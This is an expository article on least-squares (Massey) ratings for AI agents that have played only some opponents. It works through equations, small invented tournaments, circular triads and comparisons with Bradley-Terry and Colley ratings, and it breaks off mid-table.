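# Least-squares ratings for AI agents that have met only some of their opponents

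## Rating agents that have not all played each other

A least-squares rating gives each competitor one number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the observed results. If one chess program beats another heavily, their numbers should be far apart, and if the two draw, their numbers should be equal. Real results rarely fit such a scale exactly, so the method chooses the numbers that give the smallest total squared error. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (Csató, 2018) traces the method to work by Horst in 1932 on complete schedules, which Gulliksen in 1956 and Kaiser and Serlin in 1978 extended to schedules with gaps. The method can therefore rate agents that have not all played each other, as long as a chain of matches links them all.

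An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as winning a game or repairing software. Fixed tests of these systems become less useful over time, because the best models come close to full marks or have already seen the questions in their training data. Many evaluators therefore let agents, or the models inside them, compete head to head, and often have to rank them from wins and losses that don't cover every pair.

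### Why most pairs never meet

A field of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Doubling the field roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every pair play, using a platform that the data-science site Kaggle runs for games between language models. Because poker involves so much luck, they had each pair play 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 hands among ten models. They limited the field to ten so that every pair could play enough hands.

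The number of comparisons grows in the same way when a language model judges which of two answers is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 22 models to 750 prompts. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 judgements from each judge. Comparing every model with a single reference model, as popular benchmarks do, took 16,500.

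A smaller study shows what one researcher can afford. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play a turn-based war game, two at a time. The models form 105 pairs, but Ricci ran only 54 matches, with each model playing between 3 and 15. Each model cost between 0.10 and 1.91 US dollars a match, and the whole set cost about 82 dollars. Ricci recommends at least 20 matches for every pair, or 2,100 in total, which would cost about 3,600 dollars at the same prices. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but running agents that work for hours on each task would be a significant expense even for a large laboratory.

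More money would not close all the gaps, because some agents are never available at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company regularly retires older Claude models, and requests to a retired model fail. A model withdrawn in spring can never play one released in autumn, unless its weights were downloadable and someone kept a copy. Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows a model to be withdrawn from battles if its maker has a newer version in the same series or if several companies offer cheaper and better models. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and it can collect them only against models that are still in the battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records additions on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Doerschuk-Tiberi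 and colleagues expect the same problem on their own platform, where arrivals and departures can "fragment the underlying match graph".

### Five agents and four matches

Suppose that five invented agents, Auk, Bittern, Crane, Dove and Egret, play a two-player game, and that the budget allows four matches:

- Auk beats Bittern.
- Bittern beats Crane.
- Crane beats Dove.
- Crane beats Egret.

Each match is a paired comparison, a contest or judgement between two competitors that ends in a win, a loss, a tie or a margin. A visitor's vote between two chatbot answers is also a paired comparison. The comparison graph has a point for each competitor and a line between each two that have met. Here, lines connect Auk to Bittern, Bittern to Crane, and Crane to both Dove and Egret. The other six of the ten possible lines are missing. Pairings are called sparse when, as here, most possible pairs never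 meet. A schedule in which every pair meets equally often is called a round robin.

A competitor's score is its wins minus its losses, or the sum of its margins if the game has them. The choice can matter a good deal. In the *Game Arena* poker, xAI's Grok 4 came third of ten on chips won but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. The invented game has no margins, so the table counts wins and losses.

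| Agent | Wins | Losses | Score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auk | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100% |
| Bittern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Crane | 2 | 1 | +1 | 67% |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| Egret | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% |

Crane has the most wins, but both came against agents that have beaten nobody, and it lost to Bittern, which lost to Auk. Crane leads because it had two easy matches. Ranking by score only brings Auk level with Crane. This problem would not arise in a round robin, where every agent faces the same opposition. Csató points out more generally that outside a round robin, a competitor with weak opponents may win more matches than one with strong opponents.

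Dividing wins by matches does put Auk on top, but it still places Crane above Bittern, 67 per cent to 50, although the two have met and Bittern won. A win rate accounts for how many opponents an agent had but not for how strong they were. If two agents are equally strong, but one meets only opponents that it beats nine times in ten and the other meets only its equals, their win rates will settle near 90 and 50 per cent. More matches will only make those misleading figures more precise. For this reason, Ricci warns against comparing points per match between models that faced different opponents.

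Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, simulated 30 models on six kinds of schedule. On several uneven schedules, the ranking by simple averages levelled off well below the accuracy of their statistical model, even with the largest samples. But their model also corrected for biased judges, so the schedules may explain only part of the gap. Anyone who can influence the pairings also has an incentive to skew them. *am-ELO* (2025), a study of ratings for chatbot comparisons, warns that a model could climb by avoiding strong opponents and repeatedly beating weak ones.

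When a round robin would take too many matches, many organisers use the Swiss system, which pairs competitors with similar scores in each round, without rematches. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, credit it to a Swiss teacher, Julius Müller, and date its first use to a chess tournament in 1895. After Auk beat Bittern and Crane beat Dove, a Swiss organiser would have paired the two winners next. *DR-Arena* (2026), a tournament for agents that research questions on the web, uses the rule of thumb that each of n agents should meet about log₂ n others. For a hundred agents, that is 7 opponents each instead of 99, or 350 matches in total instead of 4,950. *PsychePass* (2026), which tests language models as therapists, plays four Swiss rounds because a round robin would take too many resources for a large field.

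But a Swiss schedule gives agents unequal opponents by design. An agent that keeps winning gets harder matches, and Csató and Sziklai name the trade-off between points and strength of opposition as the main challenge in ranking the players. Organisers usually consider opponents' strength only to break ties. AIcrowd's *Final Tournament Format, Scoring and Tie-Breaks*, the rules of a contest between chess-playing agents, uses it when two agents finish level on points and their head-to-head record does not separate them. Such a rule would leave Crane in first place, since no other agent has as many wins.

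### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo ratings

Most AI leaderboards allow for unequal opponents by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and a competitor of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). An agent three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three matches in four. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if u and v are the natural logarithms of the two strengths, this probability is 1 / (1 + e^(v − u)), a logistic function of their difference. On the Elo scale used in chess, a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus any constant. An agent with a lead of D points is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of its matches, counting a tie as half a win, which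 is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and 91 per cent for 400. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies this conversion to almost 1.8 million votes between chatbots. Chess Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. AI evaluators more often fit all matches at once and still call the results Elo ratings, as *CodeClash* (2025) does for tournaments between coding models. Arena also rescales its Bradley-Terry numbers to the range of chess ratings, a step it calls purely cosmetic. Least squares also works with differences between single numbers, but it treats a match result as a direct, noisy measurement of the difference rather than, as in Bradley-Terry, the outcome of a weighted coin toss.

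### Whether one number is enough, and whether the matches are

Suppose Crane now beats Auk in a fifth match. Auk has beaten Bittern, Bittern has beaten Crane, and Crane has beaten Auk. This is called a circular triad, and no ranking agrees with all three results. It may be due to chance, since three equal agents that each play the other two once, with no ties, will produce a circular triad one time in four. It may also reflect a real pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which case further matches would confirm it and one number per agent could not describe the results.

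Fang and colleagues explain the limit by counting. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has its own probability of a win, but a rating has only n − 1 free numbers, because only the differences between agents' ratings matter and one rating can be set arbitrarily. With five agents, 4 numbers must represent 10 probabilities, and with a hundred agents, 99 must represent 4,950. This works as long as strength behaves like a single quantity. Poker between language models gives some reason to doubt that it does. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini finished last of ten in *Game Arena* by a wide margin, yet won 65 per cent of its matches against Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places above it. Luck is a poor explanation over 20,000 hands, but part of the discrepancy may arise because the ranking counts chips and the 65 per cent counts matches. One upset also doesn't establish a cycle, in which A beats B,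 B beats C and C beats A.

Even when a single number per agent would describe the field well, there may be too few matches to estimate it. Without Bittern's match with Crane, the five agents would split into two groups with no matches between them, and there would be no evidence on whether Auk is better than Crane. With that match the graph is connected, but the comparison of Auk with Egret still depends on three matches, any of which might have gone the other way.

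The Bradley-Terry model also has trouble with thin records. If a competitor has won every match, a higher rating always fits its results better, so its estimated rating is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite ratings, which Ford proved in 1957: however the competitors are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Auk breaks that condition after the first four matches, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 breaks it in Ricci's war game, with seven wins out of seven. Evaluators can avoid infinite ratings by adding a penalty or a prior assumption that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, but the size of an unbeaten agent's lead then depends partly on that choice.

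Csató also distinguishes circularity from gaps in the schedule. Circular triads can occur even in a full round robin, while unequal opposition comes from missing or repeated pairings. The two are hard to tell apart in sparse data. The first four matches between the invented agents contain no closed loop, so they could not have revealed circular results. One number per agent would fit them perfectly whoever had won, so the fit is no evidence that each agent has a single underlying strength.

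Can a least-squares rating rank AI agents and model versions that have each met only some opponents, when some results are circular and some schedules are harder than others? Mathematics can establish what the method must do with a given set of results. Simulated tournaments let the experimenter check the ranking against a known true order, and sports records provide results between real opponents. Experiments on language-model comparisons can start with a complete set, remove some pairs and check whether the ranking stays the same. Leaderboards and game-playing agents show which schedules evaluators use in practice. Much of this evidence concerns the Bradley-Terry model or some other method, and it applies to least squares only with care, because Bradley-Terry and least squares can rate the same record very differently. After four matches, for example, Auk's Bradley-Terry rating is infinite,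 while its least-squares rating is an ordinary number.

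## How a least-squares rating is computed

Least squares can rate Auk, Bittern, Crane, Dove and Egret using only subtraction. Each win counts as a one-point lead, so Auk should be rated one point above Bittern, Bittern one above Crane, and Crane one above both Dove and Egret. Ratings of 1.8, 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 and −1.2 fit all four results and add up to zero, which puts Crane third even though it has the most wins.

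Subtraction is enough here because the comparison graph has no loops. When a graph has a loop, the results around it usually imply conflicting distances, so no set of ratings fits them all. The method then finds the ratings that fit best overall.

### From match results to equations

Write qᵢ for the rating of competitor i, and y for the result of a match between i and j, seen from i's side. The result is +1 if i won, −1 if i lost and 0 for a tie, or the margin if the game has one. The ratings predict a result of qᵢ − qⱼ, so the error is y − (qᵢ − qⱼ). The least-squares ratings are the ones that minimise the sum of the squared errors over all matches:

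E = Σ (y − (qᵢ − qⱼ))²

At the minimum, the derivative of E with respect to each rating is zero. Only i's own matches contribute to the derivative for qᵢ, and each contributes −2(y − qᵢ + qⱼ). The errors in i's matches must therefore cancel out, which means that i's results must add up to the same total as its rating leads over its opponents:

dᵢqᵢ − Σ mᵢⱼqⱼ = sᵢ

Here dᵢ is the number of matches i has played, mᵢⱼ is the number of times i has met j, and sᵢ is i's score. The sum runs over all other competitors. Because E is a sum of squares of linear expressions, it is convex, so any ratings that satisfy these equations give the smallest possible error.

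Each of the n competitors has one such equation, and together the equations form the system Lq = s, where q lists the ratings and s lists the scores. L is the Laplacian. Its diagonal entries are the numbers of matches each competitor played, and each other entry is minus the number of times that pair met. L depends only on the schedule, so the results affect the ratings only through the scores. If two tournaments have the same schedule and each competitor's score is the same in both, the ratings are the same, even if individual matches had different results.

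The equations determine the differences between ratings but not their overall level. This is usually fixed by requiring the ratings to add up to zero, so that a positive rating is better than average. In his 1997 thesis on sports ratings, *Statistical Models Applied*, Massey replaces any one of the n equations with this condition. That loses nothing, because each equation follows from the other n − 1. Csató notes that the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve the system grows with n³, so a hundred agents need roughly a million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

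### Seven competitors and seven matches

Csató illustrates the method with an example by Pavel Chebotarev, who studied how to rank competitors from incomplete results. Seven competitors play 7 of their 21 possible matches:

- 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 5.
- 2 beats 4, and 4 beats 6.
- 5 beats 6, 5 beats 7, and 7 beats 6.

Competitor 5, for instance, has played three matches, against 3, 6 and 7, and has a score of +1. Its equation is 3q₅ − q₃ − q₆ − q₇ = 1. The other six follow the same pattern:

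- q₁ − q₃ = 1
- q₂ − q₄ = 1
- 2q₃ − q₁ − q₅ = 0
- 2q₄ − q₂ − q₆ = 0
- 3q₆ − q₄ − q₅ − q₇ = −3
- 2q₇ − q₅ − q₆ = 0

The first four matches in the list lie on no loop, so the ratings can fit them exactly, with a gap of one point each. The only conflict is among agents 5, 6 and 7. If 5 is one point above 7, and 7 is one point above 6, then 5 is two points above 6, but they were one point apart in their own match. Fitting the first two results exactly would leave the third off by one point, for a squared error of 1. Least squares instead puts 5 above 7 by 2/3, 7 above 6 by 2/3, and 5 above 6 by 4/3. Each result is then off by 1/3, and the total squared error is 1/3.

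These three results are not circular, since competitor 5 beat both others and competitor 7 beat competitor 6. The error arises because every win counts as exactly one point, however far apart the two competitors are. An imperfect fit therefore does not prove that the results are circular, which matters when the unexplained part of the results is split into kinds.

The complete solution is below, with two further columns that add up to the rating.

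| Competitor | Matches | Score | Average result | Average rating of opponents | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 1.810 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.000 | −0.524 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 3 | +1 | 0.333 | −0.524 | −0.190 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.524 | −0.524 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.857 | −0.857 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 | −1.000 | −0.524 | −1.524 |

Competitors 1, 2 and 5 have the same score, but their ratings span two points. The gap between 1 and 2 is the more surprising, since each has played once and won, against an opponent with one win and one loss. Their ratings differ because 1's opponent beat 5, while 2's opponent beat 6, which lost all its matches. Competitor 3, with a score of zero, finishes above both 2 and 5.

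Averaging gives the same compromise around the loop. If any one of the three matches between 5, 6 and 7 is left out, the remaining six matches link all seven competitors without a loop, so subtraction gives exact ratings. The gap between 5 and 6 is two points if their own match is left out and one point in the other two cases. The average is 4/3, the same as the least-squares gap. A set of n − 1 matches that links all n competitors is called a spanning tree. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, report that the average over all spanning trees always equals the least-squares solution. They state the result for comparisons expressed as ratios, which logarithms turn into differences.

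### Average result plus average opponent

Dividing i's equation by its number of matches gives the formula behind the table:

qᵢ = sᵢ/dᵢ + (Σ mᵢⱼqⱼ)/dᵢ

The first term is i's average result, and the second is the average rating of its opponents, with each opponent counted once per match. Massey describes the rating as an average over matches. Each match gives an estimate of i's strength, equal to the opponent's rating plus the result, and i's rating is the mean of these estimates.

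*The Massey's method for sport rating* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2017) gives a small example in which team A beats C 2–0 and D 3–0, while B draws 1–1 with C and beats D 2–1. B's margins add up to +1 and C's to −2, yet both teams are rated −0.25. B's rating is its average margin of +0.5 plus its opponents' mean rating of −0.75, and C's is its average margin of −1 plus its opponents' mean rating of +0.75.

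Under the same formula, a win can lower the winner's rating. A win counts as one point above the opponent's rating, so beating an opponent that is already more than one point behind pulls the winner's average down. If competitor 1 in the example plays an eighth match and beats 6, the weakest of the seven, its rating falls from 1.810 to 0.597 and it drops from first place to second, behind 2. This can happen even when the results contain no circles. In an example by Csató and Bozóki with seven competitors and eleven comparisons, one competitor wins all three of its matches, two of them against the bottom two, and is rated below the other competitor it beat. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, a win that was nearly certain hardly changes the ratings.

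Meeting many weak opponents can therefore lower an agent's rating under least squares, whereas it would help the agent under a simple count of wins. The effect is largest when agents differ widely in strength and every win counts the same. Using margins of victory helps if they grow with the difference in strength, but this causes other problems. Massey points out that if A is 30 points better than B and B is 30 better than C, the ratings predict that A will beat C by 60, which is unrealistic in most sports. A team can also raise its rating by running up the score against a weak opponent. According to *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method*, American college teams were doing this so much by 2001 that the organisers of the national championship told its computer ranking providers to ignore margins or cap them at 21 points.

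Massey suggests replacing the margin with a function that grows more slowly. With the square root of the margin, the difference between winning by 81 and winning by 36 is 3, the same as the difference between winning by 4 and losing by 1. Counting every win as 1 is the extreme case. The choice of 1 doesn't affect the order of the ratings, because multiplying every result by the same positive number multiplies every rating by that number, as *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (Csató, 2015) shows. The order can change when one kind of result counts for more or less relative to another, such as a narrow win relative to a heavy one.

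Some matches also favour one side before they start. Massey handles home advantage by adding one more unknown to the equations, a fixed number of points for the home team. If A is rated 20 and B 18, and playing at home is worth 4 points, A should win by 6 at home and lose by 2 away. The same method would suit a game in which moving first is an advantage. Without it, an agent that happened to move first often would be rated too high.

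### Longer and longer paths

Each agent's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend on the ratings of their opponents, and so on. Solving all the equations at once gives the ratings but makes it hard to see how distant results affect them. Csató shows that one can also build up the ratings step by step.

The first estimate of each competitor's rating is its score divided by the largest number of matches that any competitor has played, which is 3 in the example. The next step averages the scores of each competitor's opponents, divides that average by 3 and adds the result to the competitor's estimate. If a competitor has played fewer than three matches, the average includes its own score once for each missing match. Later steps do the same with the scores at the end of every path of two matches, then three, and so on.

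Competitor 1 has one opponent, 3, with a score of 0, and two gaps, which its own score of 1 fills. The average is 2/3, and a third of that is 2/9, so the estimate rises from 3/9 to 5/9. The estimates for the top three competitors develop as follows:

| Longest path | Competitor 1 | Competitor 2 | Competitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.691 | 0.358 |
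| 10 | 1.508 | 0.692 | 0.618 |
| 50 | 1.806 | 0.480 | 0.807 |
| No limit | 1.810 | 0.476 | 0.810 |

Competitors 1 and 2 are tied until the computation includes paths of two matches. Competitor 3 is still behind 2 after ten steps, and the final order appears only after the thirteenth. Csató concedes that it is hard to say why paths of that length still matter, and attributes the slow progress to the small number of matches. But more matches don't always shorten the process much. In two European team chess championships, each with 38 teams and nine rounds, Csató needed seven steps for one and twelve for the other. Explaining to an agent's maker why it ranks below another agent may therefore require pointing to matches between agents that neither of the two has met.

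The procedure fails for one kind of schedule, in which the competitors form two groups, play only opponents from the other group, and all play the same number of games. The four football teams above have such a schedule, with A and B in one group and C and D in the other. A's estimate alternates between 2.5 and 1 forever. Solving the equations directly gives A's least-squares rating of 1.75, which is halfway between those values.

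Bozzo and Franceschet explain that an electrical circuit obeys the same equations. Each match is a resistor of one unit, and current enters at each competitor with a positive score and leaves at each one with a negative score. The voltages are the ratings. In the example, one unit of current enters at each of 1, 2 and 5, and three units leave at 6. Two of those units pass from 5 to 6. Of these, 4/3 flow directly and 2/3 go through 7, a route with twice the resistance. The direct current of 4/3 is the gap between the ratings of 5 and 6. The comparison helps measure how uncertain a rating difference is, since two competitors joined by many short routes are easier to compare than two joined by one long route.

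### When the ratings are unique

The ratings are unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of matches links every competitor to every other. Suppose the graph is connected and two sets of ratings both satisfy the equations and add up to zero. Let vᵢ be the difference between the two ratings of competitor i. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives Lv = 0. Multiplying the equation for each competitor i by vᵢ and adding the results shows that the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all matches is zero. Every term must then be zero, so any two competitors that have met have the same v. Since chains of matches link all competitors, they all have the same v. The v's add up to zero, so each is zero and the two sets of ratings are identical.

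If the graph is not connected, there are at least two groups with no match between them. Adding a constant to every rating in one group and subtracting a constant from every rating in another, so that the total stays at zero, does not change the rating difference between any two agents that have played each other. The error therefore stays the same, and there are infinitely many solutions. Massey gives the example of American baseball before the two major leagues began to play each other in the regular season, when no regular-season result linked the strength of one league to that of the other. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts, 2010) treats such groups as separate ranking problems.

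Kaiser and Serlin proved the condition for schedules in which each pair meets at most once, with help from the mathematician A. C. Aitken, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1978). They stressed how little data it requires. The minimum is n − 1 matches, or 99 for a hundred agents. Their example had 12 college football teams that played 24 of 66 possible games. The condition also allows comparisons between model versions that were never available at the same time, if a third agent has met both or a longer chain joins them.

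Ordinary schedules become connected quickly. Bozzo and Franceschet checked eleven seasons of Italy's top football league and found that the graph became connected after two or three rounds, 2.6 on average. An unlucky schedule can take much longer. If a league of n teams is split into two halves that first play only among themselves, the graph can stay unconnected until round n/2, or round 10 for twenty teams. In the two chess championships, Csató found that the graph was connected after the third of nine rounds. By the end, the teams had played 171 of 703 possible pairings, about a quarter.

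A unique rating can still be a poor one. Kaiser and Serlin added the University of Southern California to their football example as a thirteenth team. It had played only one of the other twelve, Notre Dame, and won. Its rating is one point above Notre Dame's, regardless of the season's other results. Similarly, a new agent that plays one match and happens to beat the leader would rank first, one point above the previous leader.

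A good fit also does not show that the ratings are reliable. Kaiser and Serlin measure the fit by the share of the squared results that the ratings account for. For the seven competitors above, this share is 20/21, or 95 per cent. In the football example, adding Southern California raised it from about 57 to 58 per cent, because a team with only one game always fits perfectly. With the minimum of n − 1 matches, as with Auk and the others, it is 100 per cent. The share measures how well the results agree with each other, not whether another set of matches would produce similar ratings.

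### Why a round robin leaves the order alone

In a round robin in which each pair meets once, every competitor plays n − 1 matches, and i's equation is (n − 1)qᵢ minus the sum of all the other ratings. As all the ratings add up to zero, the others must add up to −qᵢ. The equation becomes (n − 1)qᵢ + qᵢ = sᵢ, and therefore

qᵢ = sᵢ/n

If each pair meets m times, the rating is sᵢ/(mn) by the same argument. In both cases, ranking by rating gives the same order as ranking by score. Least squares can change the order only when the pairings are unequal, so an organiser can switch to it without affecting the ranking in a complete tournament. For the same reason, it doesn't correct a round robin for circular results or luck, so misleading scores give misleading ratings.

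The divisor is n, although each competitor has played only n − 1 matches. No competitor can play itself, so the best one faces slightly below-average opponents and the worst one faces slightly above-average opponents. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 corrects for this. It shrinks all ratings in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

Bozzo and Franceschet also calculated a limit on how far the ratings can be from sᵢ/n while a round robin is still under way. If λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, the Euclidean distance between the list of ratings and the list of scores divided by n is at most (n − λ₂)/(nλ₂) times the Euclidean length of the list of scores. λ₂ is zero for an unconnected graph, small for one that would split if a few matches were removed, and n when every pair has met. The limit therefore shrinks to zero as the schedule fills up. Correcting for opponents can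 change the ranking most where the groups of competitors are only loosely linked, and there the correction relies on the few matches between them.

### Where the method came from, and two relatives

Psychologists first developed the method to measure how people judge things such as weights or essays. Mosteller's *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (1951), like Horst's earlier work, dealt with complete schedules. Gulliksen's *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (1955) allowed for gaps, so that experiments with many items would be short enough to carry out. It was also meant to handle unanimous judgements. The standard method converted the share of people who preferred one item into a distance on a bell curve, and a share of 100 per cent has no finite distance, much as Auk has no finite Bradley-Terry rating.

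Sports statisticians came to the same equations later. Hirani and colleagues trace them to a 1976 paper by Leake on football teams, two decades after Gulliksen. In sport, the method is now usually named after Massey, who was an undergraduate when he wrote his thesis.

One close relative is the generalized row sum, which Chebotarev proposed in 1989. *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* describes it as an extension of the score to incomplete comparisons, derived both from axioms and from statistics. Its ratings x solve

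(I + εL)x = (1 + εmn)s

where I is the identity matrix, m is the largest number of times that any pair has met, and ε is a number that the user chooses. With ε = 0 the ratings are simply the scores. As ε grows, the opponents' results count for more, and in the limit x is mn times the least-squares rating, so the order is the same. Chebotarev argued that ε should not exceed 1/(m(n − 2)), which is 1/5 for the seven competitors and 1/98 for a hundred that meet at most once. By that standard, least squares corrects for opponents far too strongly.

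The other relative is Colley's system for American college football, which ignores margins. Colley starts from a rule of the mathematician Laplace that rates a team with w wins in t games at (1 + w)/(2 + t). A team that has not played gets 1/2, and one with a single win gets 2/3 where a plain win rate would give 100 per cent. The number of wins w equals half the score plus half the number of games. Colley replaces that second half, which amounts to 1/2 for each opponent, with the opponents' actual ratings. The result is

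(2I + L)r = 1 + s/2

where the 1 stands for a list of ones. One can read this as least squares with an extra assumption. If a win counts as half a point, and every competitor also plays two imaginary matches against an average opponent fixed at 1/2 and ties both, the least-squares equations turn into Colley's. The imaginary ties pull every rating towards the middle, most of all for competitors with few real matches.

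For the seven competitors, Colley's ratings are 0.685, 0.653, 0.555, 0.459, 0.534, 0.185 and 0.430. Subtracting 1/2 from each shows that they put the competitors in the same order as a generalized row sum with ε = 1/2. The four methods therefore lie on one scale:

| ε | Method | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Score | 1, 2 and 5 level; 3, 4 and 7 level; 6 |
| 1/5 | Generalized row sum at Chebotarev's limit | 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 7, 6 |
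| 1/2 | Colley | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 6 |
| No limit | Least squares | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 |

At Chebotarev's limit the method only breaks ties in this example, so 5 stays above 3 although it lost to 3. Colley's system puts 3 above 5. Only least squares also puts 3 above 2, which has never met 3 and has never lost. There are too few matches to prove any of these orders right. The choice between them depends on how far one trusts single matches, and least squares gives them full weight. Sports analysts still use both Massey's and Colley's systems, as Brown, Bu and colleagues (2024) do in *Predictive Modeling of Lower-Level English Club Soccer Using Crowd-Sourced Player Valuations*. The two systems can disagree even about four players. In an example in *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (2025), they put the bottom two in opposite orders, although Massey's method also used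 the margins there.

Colley's equations have exactly one solution for any schedule, even one that falls into unconnected groups. Adding up the equations within a group shows that its average rating is always 1/2, so the system treats all unconnected groups as equally strong, and the ratings can be misleading. Colley knew that the method relies on links between opponents, and left out games against teams from lower divisions for that reason. Without Bittern's win over Crane, least squares has no unique answer for the five agents, so the organiser can tell that a match is missing. Colley's system still rates Crane at 0.700 and Auk at 0.625, with no sign that the two are in unconnected groups.

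## What the mathematics says about circular results

After four matches, the five agents' ratings fit every result exactly and put Auk two points above Crane. If Crane then beats Auk in a fifth match, that result completes a circular triad that the first four matches could not have revealed. Auk, Bittern and Crane all end up at 0.4, and Dove and Egret at −0.6. The ratings then account for only 40 per cent of the squared results, the measure of fit that Kaiser and Serlin use.

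### Counting circular triads

The oldest measure of circularity works only for a round robin. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, showed that if every pair of n competitors meets once, without ties, the number of circular triads depends only on how many matches each competitor has won:

circular triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(wᵢ, 2)

Here wᵢ is the number of wins of competitor i, C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triads (groups of three competitors), and C(w, 2) = w(w − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among w beaten opponents. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) derives the formula by counting the triads that are not circular. Exactly one competitor in each of these triads beats both of the others, so one can count them by adding up the number of pairs of opponents that each competitor has beaten.

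Suppose the five agents complete their round robin. Auk and Bittern both beat Dove and Egret, and Dove beats Egret. Auk, Bittern and Crane then have three wins each, Dove has one and Egret has none. Of the ten triads, 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9 are not circular, so the only circular triad is Auk, Bittern and Crane.

The number of circular triads is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) proves that the maximum for n agents is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even, then extends the count to ties. Five agents can therefore have at most 5 circular triads. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, is one minus the count divided by this maximum, so the five agents have a ζ of 0.8. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to judgements by language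 models.

Equally strong agents can produce a low ζ by chance, so a low ζ does not establish a pattern like rock-paper-scissors. On average, a quarter of the triads among such agents are circular, which gives an expected ζ of 3/(n + 1) for odd n. This is 0.5 for five agents but only 0.03 for 99, so the results of a large field of equals are expected to be almost as circular as possible. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) provides confidence intervals for ζ, but they also require a complete schedule.

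The formula does not hold when pairs are missing. After the first four matches, the agents had 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0 wins, so the formula gives 10 − 1 = 9 circular triads, although no three agents had all played each other. This count is wrong because C(n, 3) includes triads with unplayed matches, and C(w, 2) includes pairs of beaten opponents that never met. One can still count the circular triads among the complete ones, but a sparse schedule has few complete triads. In the team chess championships that Csató studied, about a quarter of the pairs met. If the pairings had been random, only about one triad in 70 would have been complete.

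### A triad with one match missing

In a complete circular triad, each agent has one win and one loss, so all three scores are zero and the ratings are equal. The ratings therefore predict three ties. Each prediction is off by one point, and the ratings explain none of the sum of squared results. Hirani and colleagues use this case to illustrate the general rule that ratings can fit the results exactly only if the results add up to zero around every loop in the comparison graph, with each result taken in the direction of travel. Around the circular triad they add up to 3.

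If Crane and Auk don't play, the remaining results are Auk's win over Bittern and Bittern's win over Crane. The ratings are then 1 for Auk, 0 for Bittern and −1 for Crane. They fit both results perfectly but predict that Auk would beat Crane by two points, when Crane would have won. If Auk and Bittern don't play instead, the order is Bittern, Crane, Auk. If Bittern and Crane don't play, it is Crane, Auk, Bittern. The fit is perfect each time, and the organiser's choice of which match to skip determines who comes first.

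Repeating the same pairings does not help. Singh and Davidov (2024) prove a general version of this in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality and intransitivity*. Suppose each pair has a true average result. As matches accumulate, the least-squares ratings settle on the same values under every connected schedule only if those averages exactly equal the differences between some set of ratings. Otherwise, the values depend on how often each pair meets.

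Their example has four competitors. On average, 2 beats 1 by two points, 1 and 2 both beat 4 by two points, and 3 ties with everyone. A round robin gives competitors 1 to 4 ratings of 0, 1, 0 and −1. If each competitor meets only those with neighbouring numbers (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4), the ratings are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Competitor 4 rises from last place to joint first, although it loses to two of the other three. The example contains no circular triad, in which three competitors beat each other in a circle, so the schedule can affect the order without one if the average margins are not additive. Here, 2 beats 1 by two points and 1 beats 4 by two, but 2 beats 4 by two instead of four.

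Inconsistencies between results can appear only in loops. A spanning tree on n agents has n − 1 pairs and no loops, and each further pair that meets adds one independent loop. A connected graph with m compared pairs therefore has m − n + 1 independent loops, which combine to form all the others.

| Schedule | Agents | Compared pairs | Independent loops | Loops in a round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
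| The five agents after four matches | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
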